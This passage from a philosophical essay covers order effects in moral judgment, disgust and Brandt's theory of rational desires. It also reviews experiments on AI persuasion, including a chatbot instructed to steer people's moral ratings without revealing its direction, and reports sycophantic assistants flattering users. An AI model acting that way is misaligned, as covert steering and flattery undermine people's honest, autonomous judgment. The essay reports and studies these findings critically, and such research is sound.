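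Schwitzgebel explains the order effect by a desire for consistency. People who have just condemned pushing notice that flipping the switch also kills one person to save five, so they rate it as similarly bad. Those who have just approved of flipping the switch could reason in the same way and approve of pushing, but they "dig in their heels". Since a desire for consistency could change either verdict, the explanation must also assume that people are surer about pushing than about flipping the switch, and that they change the verdict they are less sure of.

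Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already used. Someone who has just given Push a 5 or 6 may start from there when rating Switch. Anchoring would move the two ratings toward each other, as happened. But it can't explain why they moved by different amounts unless ratings of Switch are also easier to shift. Researchers could separate anchoring from consistency by first presenting an act as bad as Push but unrelated to Switch, such as robbing a pensioner. Anchoring should still make the rating of Switch worse, but a desire to treat similar cases alike should not.

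People may also be learning from a counterexample. Suppose someone approves of flipping the switch because she believes it is always right to save the greater number. When she reads Push, she sees that this rule would also permit shoving a man to his death, which she can't accept. If she reads Push first, she has already rejected the rule by the time she reaches Switch, and she may not find another reason to approve of flipping the switch. If she reads Switch first, she answers before she sees the problem with the rule. This explanation predicts that people who read Switch first would judge it more harshly if they could answer again after reading Push.

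The first story may also change which features of the second one people notice, as the philosopher Sam Rickless suggested in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. When Switch comes first, readers may see it mainly as redirecting an existing danger. After reading Push, they may see Switch mainly as doing something that kills a person. That would resemble reappraisal, except that the new description comes from the previous case and not from another person.

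If the asymmetry applies to disgust, the guide's progression from in vitro fertilization to cloning may be less effective than it looks. Considering in vitro fertilization first would hardly change people's judgment of cloning, while considering cloning first might make in vitro fertilization seem worse. But the guide took many small steps, and the trolley experiments tested a single large one. A person who accepts Switch but rejects Push might still come to accept Push after considering a dozen intermediate cases, each only slightly different from the last.

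### When should the order make no difference?

An order effect need not be irrational, because changing one's mind after a counterexample is ordinary learning. Horne and Livengood develop this reply in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017). They distinguish updating effects, which researchers measure while participants are still working through the items, from genuine ordering effects, which remain after everyone has seen all of them. People who rate Switch second have already read another story, so they may know more, or have thought of more, than people who rate it first.

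Horne and Livengood use this distinction against the argument that moral intuitions are unreliable because they depend on order. They argue that there is plenty of evidence of updating effects, but that these don't make intuitions unreliable, because updating is learning. They say there is little evidence of genuine ordering effects. They add that order also affects perception, so anyone who rejected every kind of judgment that order can affect would have to distrust her own eyes. Schwitzgebel replies that the size and frequency of the effects matter, and that order changed the answers of roughly 10 to 20% of people in the moral cases he and Cushman tried.

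Probability theory gives a precise version of the distinction. Suppose the woman thinks it twice as likely as not that cloning would harm the child, which is odds of 2 to 1. The guide then shows her two reports. Report A, on the health of cloned animals, is three times as likely to read as it does if cloning is harmful as it would be if cloning is harmless. Report B, on how well identical twins do, is only a quarter as likely. These figures, 3 and 1/4, are the reports' likelihood ratios. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, tells her to multiply:

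final odds = starting odds × ratio for A × ratio for B = 2 × 3 × 1/4 = 1.5.

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%. She reaches the same figure if she reads B first, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. But she would be at 86% after reading only A and 33% after reading only B. A researcher who questioned her then would find a large order effect, although she had reasoned perfectly. If the reports overlap, so that each is less informative after the other, the ratio for each step depends on the order, but the product does not.

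Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, calls this property order independence and notes that research on how people revise beliefs over time has largely focused on it. It holds only if the person ends up with the same information in both orders and remembers all of it, and if the sequence itself is not informative. In Horne and Livengood's example of an informative sequence, a face that smiles and then frowns means something different from a face that frowns and then smiles. The woman might also reasonably infer from the guide's choice of order, for instance, that it considers the first case the most important. The researchers' random orders could not justify such an inference.

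Feelings make the conditions harder to meet. If the woman treats her revulsion at a case as evidence, and a case revolts her less after a month of milder ones, then the two orders give her different evidence from the same cases. Bayes' rule doesn't require her to draw the same conclusion from different evidence. Someone would still have to decide whether to trust her fresh reaction or her practised one.

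Schwitzgebel doubts that professional philosophers learned anything from two trolley stories they had known for years. In the 2015 experiment, the 77% of philosophers who said they were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect were no less affected by order than the rest. This is good evidence that new information did not cause the effect, though a familiar story can still remind someone of a consideration she had stopped thinking about. A perfectly rational person would not need the reminder, but that is a demanding standard for real people.

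The question about double effect came after participants had read every story, so any influence of order on the answers counts as a genuine ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's definition. It is also the result that failed to replicate in 2015. The trolley experiments therefore establish that order changes the verdicts people give along the way, and leave it uncertain whether the change survives once they have seen everything. Researchers could find out by letting participants read both stories in either order and then rate both again on a single page. If the two groups still disagreed, their disagreement could not come from having read different stories. (Whether such a disagreement would mean that an extrapolation has no single answer is a separate question.)

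### Arguments about incest

A person who reflects also encounters arguments, and she would need time to tell good ones from bad. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested whether time helps people do this, using a story in which an adult brother and sister have consensual sex. Psychologists use the story to study moral dumbfounding, and most readers find it revolting.

Participants read the story and then an argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Some read the strong argument that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, and that this is no reason to condemn a couple who use contraception. Others read the weak argument that sex between siblings puts more love into the world. Some had to judge the siblings right away, while others first had two minutes to think. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when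 they had time to think.

We would expect this result if reflection makes people responsive to reasons. If time alone had made people more lenient, it should have done so with the weak argument too. The experiment is also directly relevant to disgust, because the strong argument explains where the feeling comes from and why it may be misplaced in this case.

The finding has not held up. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications by Herec and colleagues with Czech students, each with many more participants than the original. Among the first 347 students, neither the strength of the argument, the time to think, nor the combination of the two made a detectable difference. Among the next 717, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive, but the effect was very small and no larger for those who had two minutes to reflect. Herec and colleagues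 conclude that the original effect either does not exist or depends on the setting or the kind of participant.

FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two more failed replications of the 2012 paper. At least one was of a different experiment, in which people made more utilitarian judgments after solving puzzles that reward careful thought. That failure is evidence against the broader idea that prompting people to reflect changes their moral judgments, but it does not retest the incest result.

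There is weak evidence that a better argument moves people a little, and no good evidence that two minutes of thought helps them recognize it. This doesn't show that disgusted people ignore reasons, because they may reject the argument's premises. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* recounts that interviewers in the dumbfounding studies reminded participants of the story's safeguards whenever they objected. But a reader may not believe that the siblings' contraception was certain to work or that their relationship would be unharmed, and an argument that assumes both is not strong for that reader. Researchers would have to ask about these beliefs before interpreting a refusal to be persuaded.

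### What these experiments leave untested

Each of these experiments lasted a single session. Schwitzgebel agrees with Horne and Livengood that reading two stories is unlikely to have a lasting effect on a philosopher's beliefs, but he worries that the same philosopher may lean one way on Monday and another on Thursday. For a guide, this instability would matter most if someone recorded the person's values at the end of one session and acted on them.

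Longer sequences might have more lasting effects. In another comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka applies this idea to his own field. In some trolley cases, the side-track loops back toward the five, so the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person. Most moral philosophers find it acceptable to divert the boxcar in these cases too, and Otsuka suspects this is because they first encountered a looping case alongside Switch. In a lecture, he showed students a case like Push and then a looping case, before they had seen Switch. By a show of hands, most of those willing to give an opinion rejected intervening in either case. In a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

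Most of the evidence also comes from a few stories about killing, and the pattern doesn't hold consistently even in similar ones. In the 2012 experiment, two pairs of stories comparing active harm with failure to help, such as snatching away a drowning person's life preserver and declining to offer one's own, showed order effects in opposite directions. Nobody could have predicted the direction for a new pair from the trolley results alone, so we can't yet predict it for cloning.

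Disgust is mostly missing from this research. In the trolley experiments, people rated how bad an act was, not how disgusting they found it. The incest experiments used a disgusting act, but varied the argument and the time to think rather than the order, and measured only how acceptable people found the act. A closer test of the woman's six weeks would show two groups the same series of reproductive technologies in opposite orders, one starting with in vitro fertilization and the other with cloning. After seeing the whole series, and again a month later, both groups would rate their disgust at each case and give their verdict on it. If the groups differed in disgust but agreed in their verdicts, the order would have changed only how they felt. If they still disagreed about cloning after a month, the guide's choice of starting point would have had a lasting effect on what they believed.

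## How far can an AI system move people's moral reactions?

In the experiments on repetition, reappraisal and order, participants read the same headlines or the same two stories regardless of how they responded. An AI guide can base each step on the person's last answer. It can also try all three techniques in one evening and see which of them work on that person.

### What a guide controls

In the cloning example, the guide made at least seven kinds of choice.

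| The guide chooses | In the woman's six weeks |
|---|---|
| Which facts and cases appear | Interviews with infertile couples, but perhaps none with people who worry about a clone's childhood |
| How vivid they are | Recorded interviews instead of statistics |
| How it describes them | "Later-born twin" instead of "clone" |
| What order they come in | In vitro fertilization first, cloning last |
| How long and how often it presents them | An hour each evening |
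| How it uses what it knows about her | Starting from a procedure she has never minded |
| When and how it asks for her opinion | Right after an interview, when her sympathy is strongest |

Even asking for her opinion, seemingly the most innocent of these, can help to shape it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form a preference at the moment someone asks for it. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the two figures were equivalent. Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. If the guide asked the woman every evening whether she still objected to cloning, an early, hesitant "maybe not" could become a firm position.

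### Political opinions

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI are about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each chat with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

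When the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group. When they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved opinion by 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than the plain instruction. (This kind of reframing concerns arguments for a policy, so the result tells us little about giving a disgusting object a new description.)

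Information about the participant hardly made the models more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and trained others on such information along with details like age and political party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. The finding may not apply to the guide in the cloning example, which would have much more information about the woman, including which of yesterday's arguments had moved her.

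The team also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, mostly by machine, and rated 81% of them accurate. But the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions called for information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have increased persuasion, because a model told to make things up produced more of them without becoming more persuasive. More likely, a model that tries to make many claims gets a larger share of them wrong.

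The following year, much of the same team compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 participants chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader and did not learn which. Three of the experiments concerned British policy questions. Compared with a chat on a non-political subject, AI moved opinion about 13 points further, elite debaters 8.3, professional canvassers 6.9, and ordinary online workers 4.7. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

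AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered within a second, in almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. Accuracy mattered less, since false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

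It is still unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add a little evidence, or raise the chance that someone hears the argument she finds most convincing. If so, the woman would at least be responding to reasons, though perhaps to false or one-sided ones. But people may also take the sheer number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, in which case their content would hardly matter. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data do not distinguish between these explanations. Under any of them, a guide could be very persuasive without saying anything false, as long as it had enough true claims for one side and left out those for the other.

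Most of the change had worn off by September 2026, when the team surveyed participants from the three policy experiments again. 2,782 of them answered, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, although the researchers had thought its effect might fade faster because its long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

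These figures come from short conversations, and it is unclear whether many conversations would sustain the change or add to it. The woman had 42 evenings with her guide. If each evening restored what had faded since the last one, the change could stay near its peak for as long as the sessions continued, and it would look permanent in a survey taken during those weeks.

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked participants to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 to keep or give away about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

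### Moral advice

Opinions about a policy depend partly on what the policy would do, so people have good reason to revise them when they learn new facts. New facts may give people less reason to revise moral verdicts. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied these verdicts using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online.

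In their first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice from GPT-4o that favoured either the selfish or the generous choice. Those who read the selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point scale. The advice worked equally well whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate, although participants rated the philosopher more reliable.

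The second experiment tested whether the quality of a chatbot's earlier advice affects its influence. The 490 participants first asked a chatbot about problems of their own choosing, and half of them received deliberately useless answers. One person whose teammates were not doing their share was advised to try daily interpretive dance. Participants rated this version far lower than the sensible one, yet its later advice on a moral dilemma influenced them just as much.

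In the third experiment, with 663 participants, the chatbot always recommended the selfish choice. It gave good reasons, absurd reasons (for example, that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated), or no reasons, only a restatement of the problem. The absurd reasons backfired, pushing people about 7 points toward the generous choice. Good reasons were not detectably more persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the advice as long as it seemed good enough.

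Another possible explanation is that the bare recommendation prompted participants to work out for themselves the good reasons for selling the laptop online, which are mostly about what an extra $100 is worth. The biology of cloning is less obvious, so a guide that teaches it may well add something. Still, the experiment shows how easily good reasons can accompany a change without causing it. If the woman changed her mind on the evening when the guide told her what it thought of cloning, she might sincerely credit the biology, although the guide's opinion alone would have had the same effect.

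Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot that was closer to a guide, because it steered people without telling them in which direction. Fifty-three adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. Participants discussed four of the acts with the chatbot for five minutes each. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

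The chatbot was instructed to act as a neutral coach, make its points through questions and comparisons, and never reveal which way it was leading the conversation. If a participant had rated an act above 5, it raised mitigating factors, such as the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure of the situation. If the rating was below 5, it raised aggravating factors, such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives. A fair-minded person might raise any of these considerations, but the chatbot chose them to move the rating in a particular direction.

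Ratings of the acts the steering chatbot excused fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and ratings of the acts it criticized rose from 3.2 to 4.4. After two weeks the averages were 6.8 and 4.7. The figures for the criticized acts come from only 26 people. Opinions about how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed less consistently. Participants found the steering chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the steering. This is weak evidence, since a person can notice that a chatbot has an agenda and still like it.

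A bigger problem is that the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them a second time. Drift alone can't explain the immediate effect, because ratings of the acts that participants had not discussed did not change detectably within the session. Over the following two weeks, however, the undiscussed acts with ratings above 5 also came to seem less immoral, so some of the leniency at the end would probably have appeared without the chatbot. Five minutes with an even-handed partner might also have moderated people's verdicts just as much, and a conversation about cats and dogs can't rule that out. Randomizing which way the chatbot argued would have helped to separate steering from ordinary reflection.

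### What people hand over to assistants

Outside the laboratory, people often ask an assistant for a verdict without being told to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. One thing they looked for was "value judgment distortion potential", meaning that a user delegates moral judgments to the assistant. In some conversations, the assistant called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about the relationship, without helping the user clarify her own values.

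The most common severe problem, a conversation that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred less than once in a thousand conversations, so severe delegation of moral judgment was even rarer. Rates of such problems were considerably higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. They also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations on which users had left feedback, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why.

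In the same feedback, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms. Developers use human ratings in training, which can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic guide could tell one woman that her revulsion at cloning was wise and tell another, who was ashamed of hers, that she was outgrowing it, without favoring either view. Both women would become surer of what they already thought, and both might rate the sessions highly.

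Chat logs can't show how much anyone's values have changed. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. A transcript seldom shows what a user believed a month earlier or did a month later, and it can't show what the user would have concluded without the assistant. Someone who asks whether her brother is toxic may have already decided. Some users sent messages that the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", which is direct evidence of harm. But a slow change of values would be hard to find this way, because the woman's six weeks would appear as 42 separate conversations, each of which might look harmless.

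### From political opinions to disgust

None of these experiments measured disgust. One of Teng and colleagues' eight acts came closest, in which a very drunk woman makes out with several strangers on a city bus. Some people would presumably condemn this as indecent rather than harmful, but the researchers do not report its results separately. How far these findings apply to disgust is therefore a matter of judgment.

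The results on political opinion probably apply best to the part of a moral verdict that depends on beliefs. Someone who condemns cloning because she thinks clones are copies grown to order could change her mind on learning otherwise, as people do about policies. Her initial opposition would not necessarily prevent this. In the 2025 experiments, the models moved people who had disagreed at the start by 15 points on average, compared with 9 for all participants, though people who disagree also have more room to move. But Teng and colleagues deliberately chose acts that people find only moderately wrong. A few minutes of argument may change her verdict on cloning less if nearly everyone around her shares it.

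The donation results bear less directly on the question, because people can give 21 pence more to a children's charity without changing their view of right and wrong. They do suggest that a conversation can affect what people do without first changing their moral judgment. The prison guard could likewise still believe the beatings were wrong and let a persuasive colleague or AI talk him into holding the door, though he would have far more at stake than a pound.

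These experiments provide the least evidence about the feeling of disgust itself. More claims about filtration would do little for the reluctant water drinker, who doesn't doubt the filtration. The AI systems relied almost entirely on words, in conversations that typically lasted less than 15 minutes. A guide that showed people photographs and video over six weeks could also use repeated exposure, although the effect of exposure on disgust tends to be slow and narrow.

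## If disgust fades under vivid facts, was it mistaken?

Suppose that after six weeks of exposure the woman no longer finds cloning revolting, and that everything the guide showed her was true. Some philosophers would take this as a sign that her revulsion had been irrational, because it faded when she faced the facts. Richard Brandt worked out the most detailed version of this view in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), and his test looks much like what the guide did.

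### Brandt's test

Brandt wanted to replace talk about what is good with talk about what people rationally desire, so he needed a way to tell which desires are rational. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the test also covers aversions and concerns intrinsic ones, which a person would keep even if she disregarded all the likely consequences. The reluctant water drinker has an intrinsic aversion, since she doesn't expect the water to harm her. A traveller who avoids the tap water abroad for fear of illness has an extrinsic one, which should disappear once she learns that the water is safe.

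Brandt called his test cognitive psychotherapy. A person tests a desire by repeatedly calling the relevant information to mind, in an "ideally vivid" way and at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, and irrational if it would not survive. Brandt counts information as relevant if thinking of it would change what the person wants or does.

Brandt's method does not require a therapist. He drew on research on therapy but kept only the elements that he thought worked through facts and logic. He excluded the prestige of another person, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these could introduce values that the facts do not support.

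Brandt kept repetition because old feelings often outlast the beliefs that went with them. Adrian Piper gives an example in "Brandt's Instrumentalism", a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*. Children who expect their parents to punish them for playing may become joyless adults with an aversion to relaxation and humour. They know that nobody will punish them now, but that has not undone years of association. If they reminded themselves of it often and vividly, the aversion might fade, and Brandt would say that the aversion had rested on a false connection between play in general and what happened in one family.

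### The three cases

Disgust at recycled water seems well suited to this test. The customer associates the water with sewage, and she already accepts that the treatment removes the sewage. If she pictured the filters and laboratory results every time she lifted a glass, and her disgust faded after a month, it would be natural to conclude that the disgust had depended on an association the facts don't support. A guide that helped her do this would benefit her.

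The same reasoning seems to permit most of what the guide did about cloning, since it repeatedly presented true facts vividly. But Brandt excludes the influence of prestige, so the test would rule out a change of mind that happened because she took the guide for an authority, as participants in the experiments on moral advice may have done. The test does not rule out the photographs or the number of times she looked at them.

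The prison guard's hundreds of hours of footage are accurate, nobody in them praises the beatings, and nobody rewards him for watching. If his revulsion fades, it counts as irrational under Brandt's test. On Brandt's definition, the medical details of a beating are relevant as long as thinking about them changes what the guard wants, even if they have no bearing on whether the beating is wrong. Brandt also cannot easily object that the footage stopped informing the guard after the first few hours, because the adults who dislike play need the same reminder many times too.

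The test can also err in the other direction. Brandt accepted that some desires and aversions resist extinction because people learned them so firmly in childhood, and he counted these as rational. Sennett objects that this makes an alcoholic's drinking rational if he still wants to drink after fully understanding that he has lost his family, job and friends because of it. Disgust presents the same problem, since it tends to resist exposure more than fear does. A customer's disgust at clean water would count as rational if it never faded, and a guard's disgust at beatings would count as irrational if he got used to them, though most people would say the opposite about both.

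Sennett mentions a possible repair that would call desires irrational if the process would change them, rational if it would create or strengthen them, and neither if it would have no effect. The customer's persistent disgust would then no longer count as rational, but the guard's revulsion would still count as irrational because it faded.

More fundamentally, Brandt needs to show that a desire fades under his process because of the facts, and not merely because of how the person encounters them. Repetition and vividness are not themselves facts or logic, and Sennett sees no principled reason for Brandt to keep them while excluding relaxation. We don't ordinarily need to hear a fact many times, or in vivid terms, to believe it. Drugs and conditioning can also remove a desire, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the desire was irrational. Effron's experiments on repetition suggest that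 the difference between these causes is real and that a person could easily miss it.

We can usually draw this distinction for beliefs. A drug might make someone stop believing that the earth is round, but we know independently what counts as evidence about the earth's shape, and the drug doesn't. For intrinsic desires and aversions, Brandt's test was supposed to supply the standard, so he can't appeal to a separate one to decide which ways of fading count.

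### Almost any learned liking might fade

Brandt saw that his test might count too many desires as irrational. Most likings begin with some association, and a person can always remind herself that the thing in front of her differs from what first produced the feeling. In a passage Piper quotes, Brandt lists a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother, and even the desire for one's own happiness as examples of what such reminders might remove. He conceded that calling a desire irrational whenever they could conceivably weaken it would imply "the irrationality of virtually all learned likes and desires".

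Brandt therefore retreated to a narrower claim, that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". Piper argues that "actually" adds nothing here, because what would happen under certain conditions is still hypothetical, so Brandt has not moved beyond what we can merely conceive. If he had said that a desire is irrational when the process *will* diminish it, he would have had to wait and see in every case. He needed to judge in advance because he wanted to argue that benevolent desires are rational.

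This criticism seems too strong, because "would actually" can mean something definite even when nobody runs the test. A wine glass could conceivably survive a fall onto a stone floor, but we can know that it would actually break because we have seen similar glasses break.

Piper's point about having to wait is harder to avoid in practice. Psychologists know that disgust fades slowly and that the change rarely spreads far, but they can't predict whether a given woman's revulsion at cloning would survive six weeks of photographs. Someone could find out by showing her the photographs, but by then she might have lost the feeling whose rationality was in question, and Brandt's test includes no way to restore it if the experiment proves to be a mistake.

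The retreat also doesn't change the guard's case, since his revulsion really would fade. Some affections may fade in the same way. If someone were vividly reminded for months that his mother is only one of many kind people, and that he loves her because of an accident of birth, his love might well cool without any mistake in it being revealed. Piper concludes that Brandt has described psychologically healthy desires, not rational ones. Even as a test of health, Brandt's account would be hard to apply to the guard, because most people would regard his growing calm as damage.

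### One fact, several vivid pictures

Even a test based only on whether a desire survives vivid facts needs a definition of a vivid presentation. Velleman (1988) argues in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that different ways of representing the same facts can affect people's desires differently. If so, "ideally vivid" does not pick out a single test, and a desire might pass under one representation and fail under another.

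Take the fact that a clone has nearly the same genes as an older person. A guide could convey it with a film of two sisters of different ages laughing at the same joke. It could also show a toddler next to a photograph of her mother at two, with no visible difference between them. Both are accurate and vivid, but the film might calm the woman and the photograph might unsettle her. Showing her both would not solve the problem, because someone would have to decide how long she spent on each and which she saw last. (David Sobel has raised a related difficulty about the order in which a fully informed person would have her experiences, which bears on whether an extrapolation has one answer.)

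Vivid facts can also create disgust. The philosopher Allan Gibbard gives the example of someone who dwells on what is happening inside a dinner companion's digestive tract. Everything he pictures is true, and it may well put him off the meal and the company. Nobody would say he had discovered a reason to eat alone, or that his earlier pleasure in dining with friends had depended on ignorance. He should think about something else if that would bring back his appetite.

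The same bodily facts can have the opposite effect. In *Hiding from humanity*, Nussbaum (2004) quotes a letter from D. H. Lawrence to Ottoline Morrell about the line in *Lady Chatterley's Lover* where a man tells a woman he is glad that her body excretes. Lawrence thought it would have helped to keep Morrell's heart warm if she had heard this when she was young and in love. Gibbard's diner and Lawrence's lover have much the same facts in mind but think about them differently, and neither seems to have made an error that picturing the facts more vividly would correct.

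Vividness can still help people understand a fact. Someone who watches a film about malaria may grasp for the first time how much her money could do, as Denny would have. But she can then state what she has grasped and consider, in a calmer moment, whether it is a reason to give. Gibbard's diner can state his fact too, and it is plainly no reason to leave the table. So we need some way to decide whether a fact is a reason other than checking whether a vivid picture of it moved the person.

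### Why should a subjectivist idealize?

Brandt and the idealizing subjectivists both assume that a person's informed attitudes have more authority than her present ones. In a 2005 paper, the philosopher David Enoch asked why a subjectivist should accept this. We check a watch's battery because the time is independent of the watch, and a watch with a flat battery may show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, we would have no such reason to check the battery, because any reading would be correct. Subjectivists think that people's attitudes make things valuable in roughly this way, so it is unclear why they should want to improve the attitudes first.

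They could answer that idealization gives more plausible results, but then they would be choosing the procedure to fit verdicts they already accepted. A better answer is that present attitudes often need correction by their own standards. For example, telling Yudkowsky's Fred which box holds the diamond helps him get something he already wants. The same answer covers whatever part of the woman's revulsion came from her false idea of cloning. But it doesn't justify showing her photographs repeatedly for weeks, because she wouldn't need that to correct her idea. It also doesn't justify showing the guard hundreds of hours of footage, because he never wanted anything the footage would help him get.

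That suggests a modest kind of idealization, as does a recent debate about welfare. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three kinds of preference that might determine how well off someone is: actual preferences, which she happens to have; informed preferences, which she can form from accurate information and considered judgment; and ideal preferences, which she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli defends theories based on informed preferences and calls those based on ideal preferences "extreme (and untenable)".

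Fumagalli reports Don Loeb's criticism of ideal preferences, that a fully informed version of a person might differ from her so much that it is hard to see why its wishes should matter to her good. A theory of informed preferences avoids this problem by requiring less information. Fumagalli allows the amount required to vary with the person and the choice. By this standard, the woman might need only an accurate account of what cloning involves and of the child's likely life, which would take an evening or two.

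The drawback of limiting idealization is that someone has to decide how much is enough. If the woman were still opposed to cloning after the second evening but at ease after the fortieth, the choice of where to stop would determine her informed preference. Fumagalli does not think such variation is a problem in itself, and for a theory of welfare it may not be. The variation is more troubling if the guide chooses the stopping point. Fumagalli is also writing about what makes a person better off, whereas the woman wants to know whether cloning is wrong. His defence can therefore support a limit on idealization here, but it does not settle her question.

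Peter Railton tried to deal with the differences between a person and her ideal counterpart by making the counterpart an adviser. On his account, something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to desire it. In his example, Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but an informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help him, and would want the actual Lonnie to want those. Lonnie need not share all of his adviser's tastes. Similarly, a fully informed guard might no longer feel anything about beatings and yet advise his actual self to stay away from the footage. But he might also see no reason to give that advice, because he no longer minds having become indifferent.

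Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that such advice has any authority over the actual person. Suppose David is lonely in a foreign city and doesn't know about a music festival nearby. If an informed David would want him to go because he already loves music, the account relies on his present desires, and Railton wanted it to be more independent of them. If David would come to love music only in the idealized state, it is unclear why that gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, a reason to go. And if we can't tell what the informed David would want, Zhuang thinks the account becomes circular, because it explains what is good for David by desires it leaves unexplained.

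The circularity charge is the least convincing part, because David's informed desires could have an explanation nobody has found yet. Relying on present desires is a problem for Railton, who is a realist, but a subjectivist can accept it. The authority objection applies to both. If someone told the woman on the first evening that six weeks of sessions would leave her at ease with cloning, she could accept the forecast and still ask why it should count against the revulsion she feels now. Zhuang also mentions Eden Lin's more radical position, that theories of welfare don't need to idealize at all. This avoids Enoch's question, but it would leave the woman with her false picture of cloning.

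### Is disgust worth keeping as evidence?

A shorter defense of the guide is that if disgust is bad at detecting wrongdoing, a person who loses it has lost nothing of value, whether facts or repetition removed it. On this view, removing disgust needs no more justification than disconnecting a smoke alarm that goes off at random.

History gives this argument much of its force. Nussbaum sets the letter from Lawrence beside a passage from *Mein Kampf* in which Hitler describes finding a Jew in every kind of cultural filth, like a maggot in a rotting body. People who absorbed such images presumably felt real disgust, but they learned nothing true about Jews from it. McConnell and Kennett give a similar example, disgust at interracial marriage. In both cases, people felt disgust at others who had done nothing wrong, and the feeling seemed to confirm that those others had done wrong.

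Most critics of disgust assume that it strongly influences moral judgment, and object that its influence is bad. May (2016) disputes that the influence is strong in *Repugnance as Performance Error*. Kass's argument depends on disgust producing people's condemnation of cloning. If people feel disgust only because they already condemn cloning, their disgust is evidence that they hold a moral belief, but not that the belief is true.

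To test whether disgust affects judgment, researchers have induced it by means unrelated to the act being judged, such as a foul smell, a film of an unflushed toilet, or hypnosis. *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust* (May, 2018) describes an experiment in which Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel disgust whenever they read a certain word. When the word appeared in a story about bribery, participants rated the bribery 91 out of 100 for wrongness, compared with 79 without the disgust, so both groups clearly condemned it. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin reviewed 50 such studies and found that disgust raised the average judgment by about a tenth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.11), the usual measure of how much individual ratings vary. Among the unpublished studies, the effect was practically zero (*d* = −0.01).

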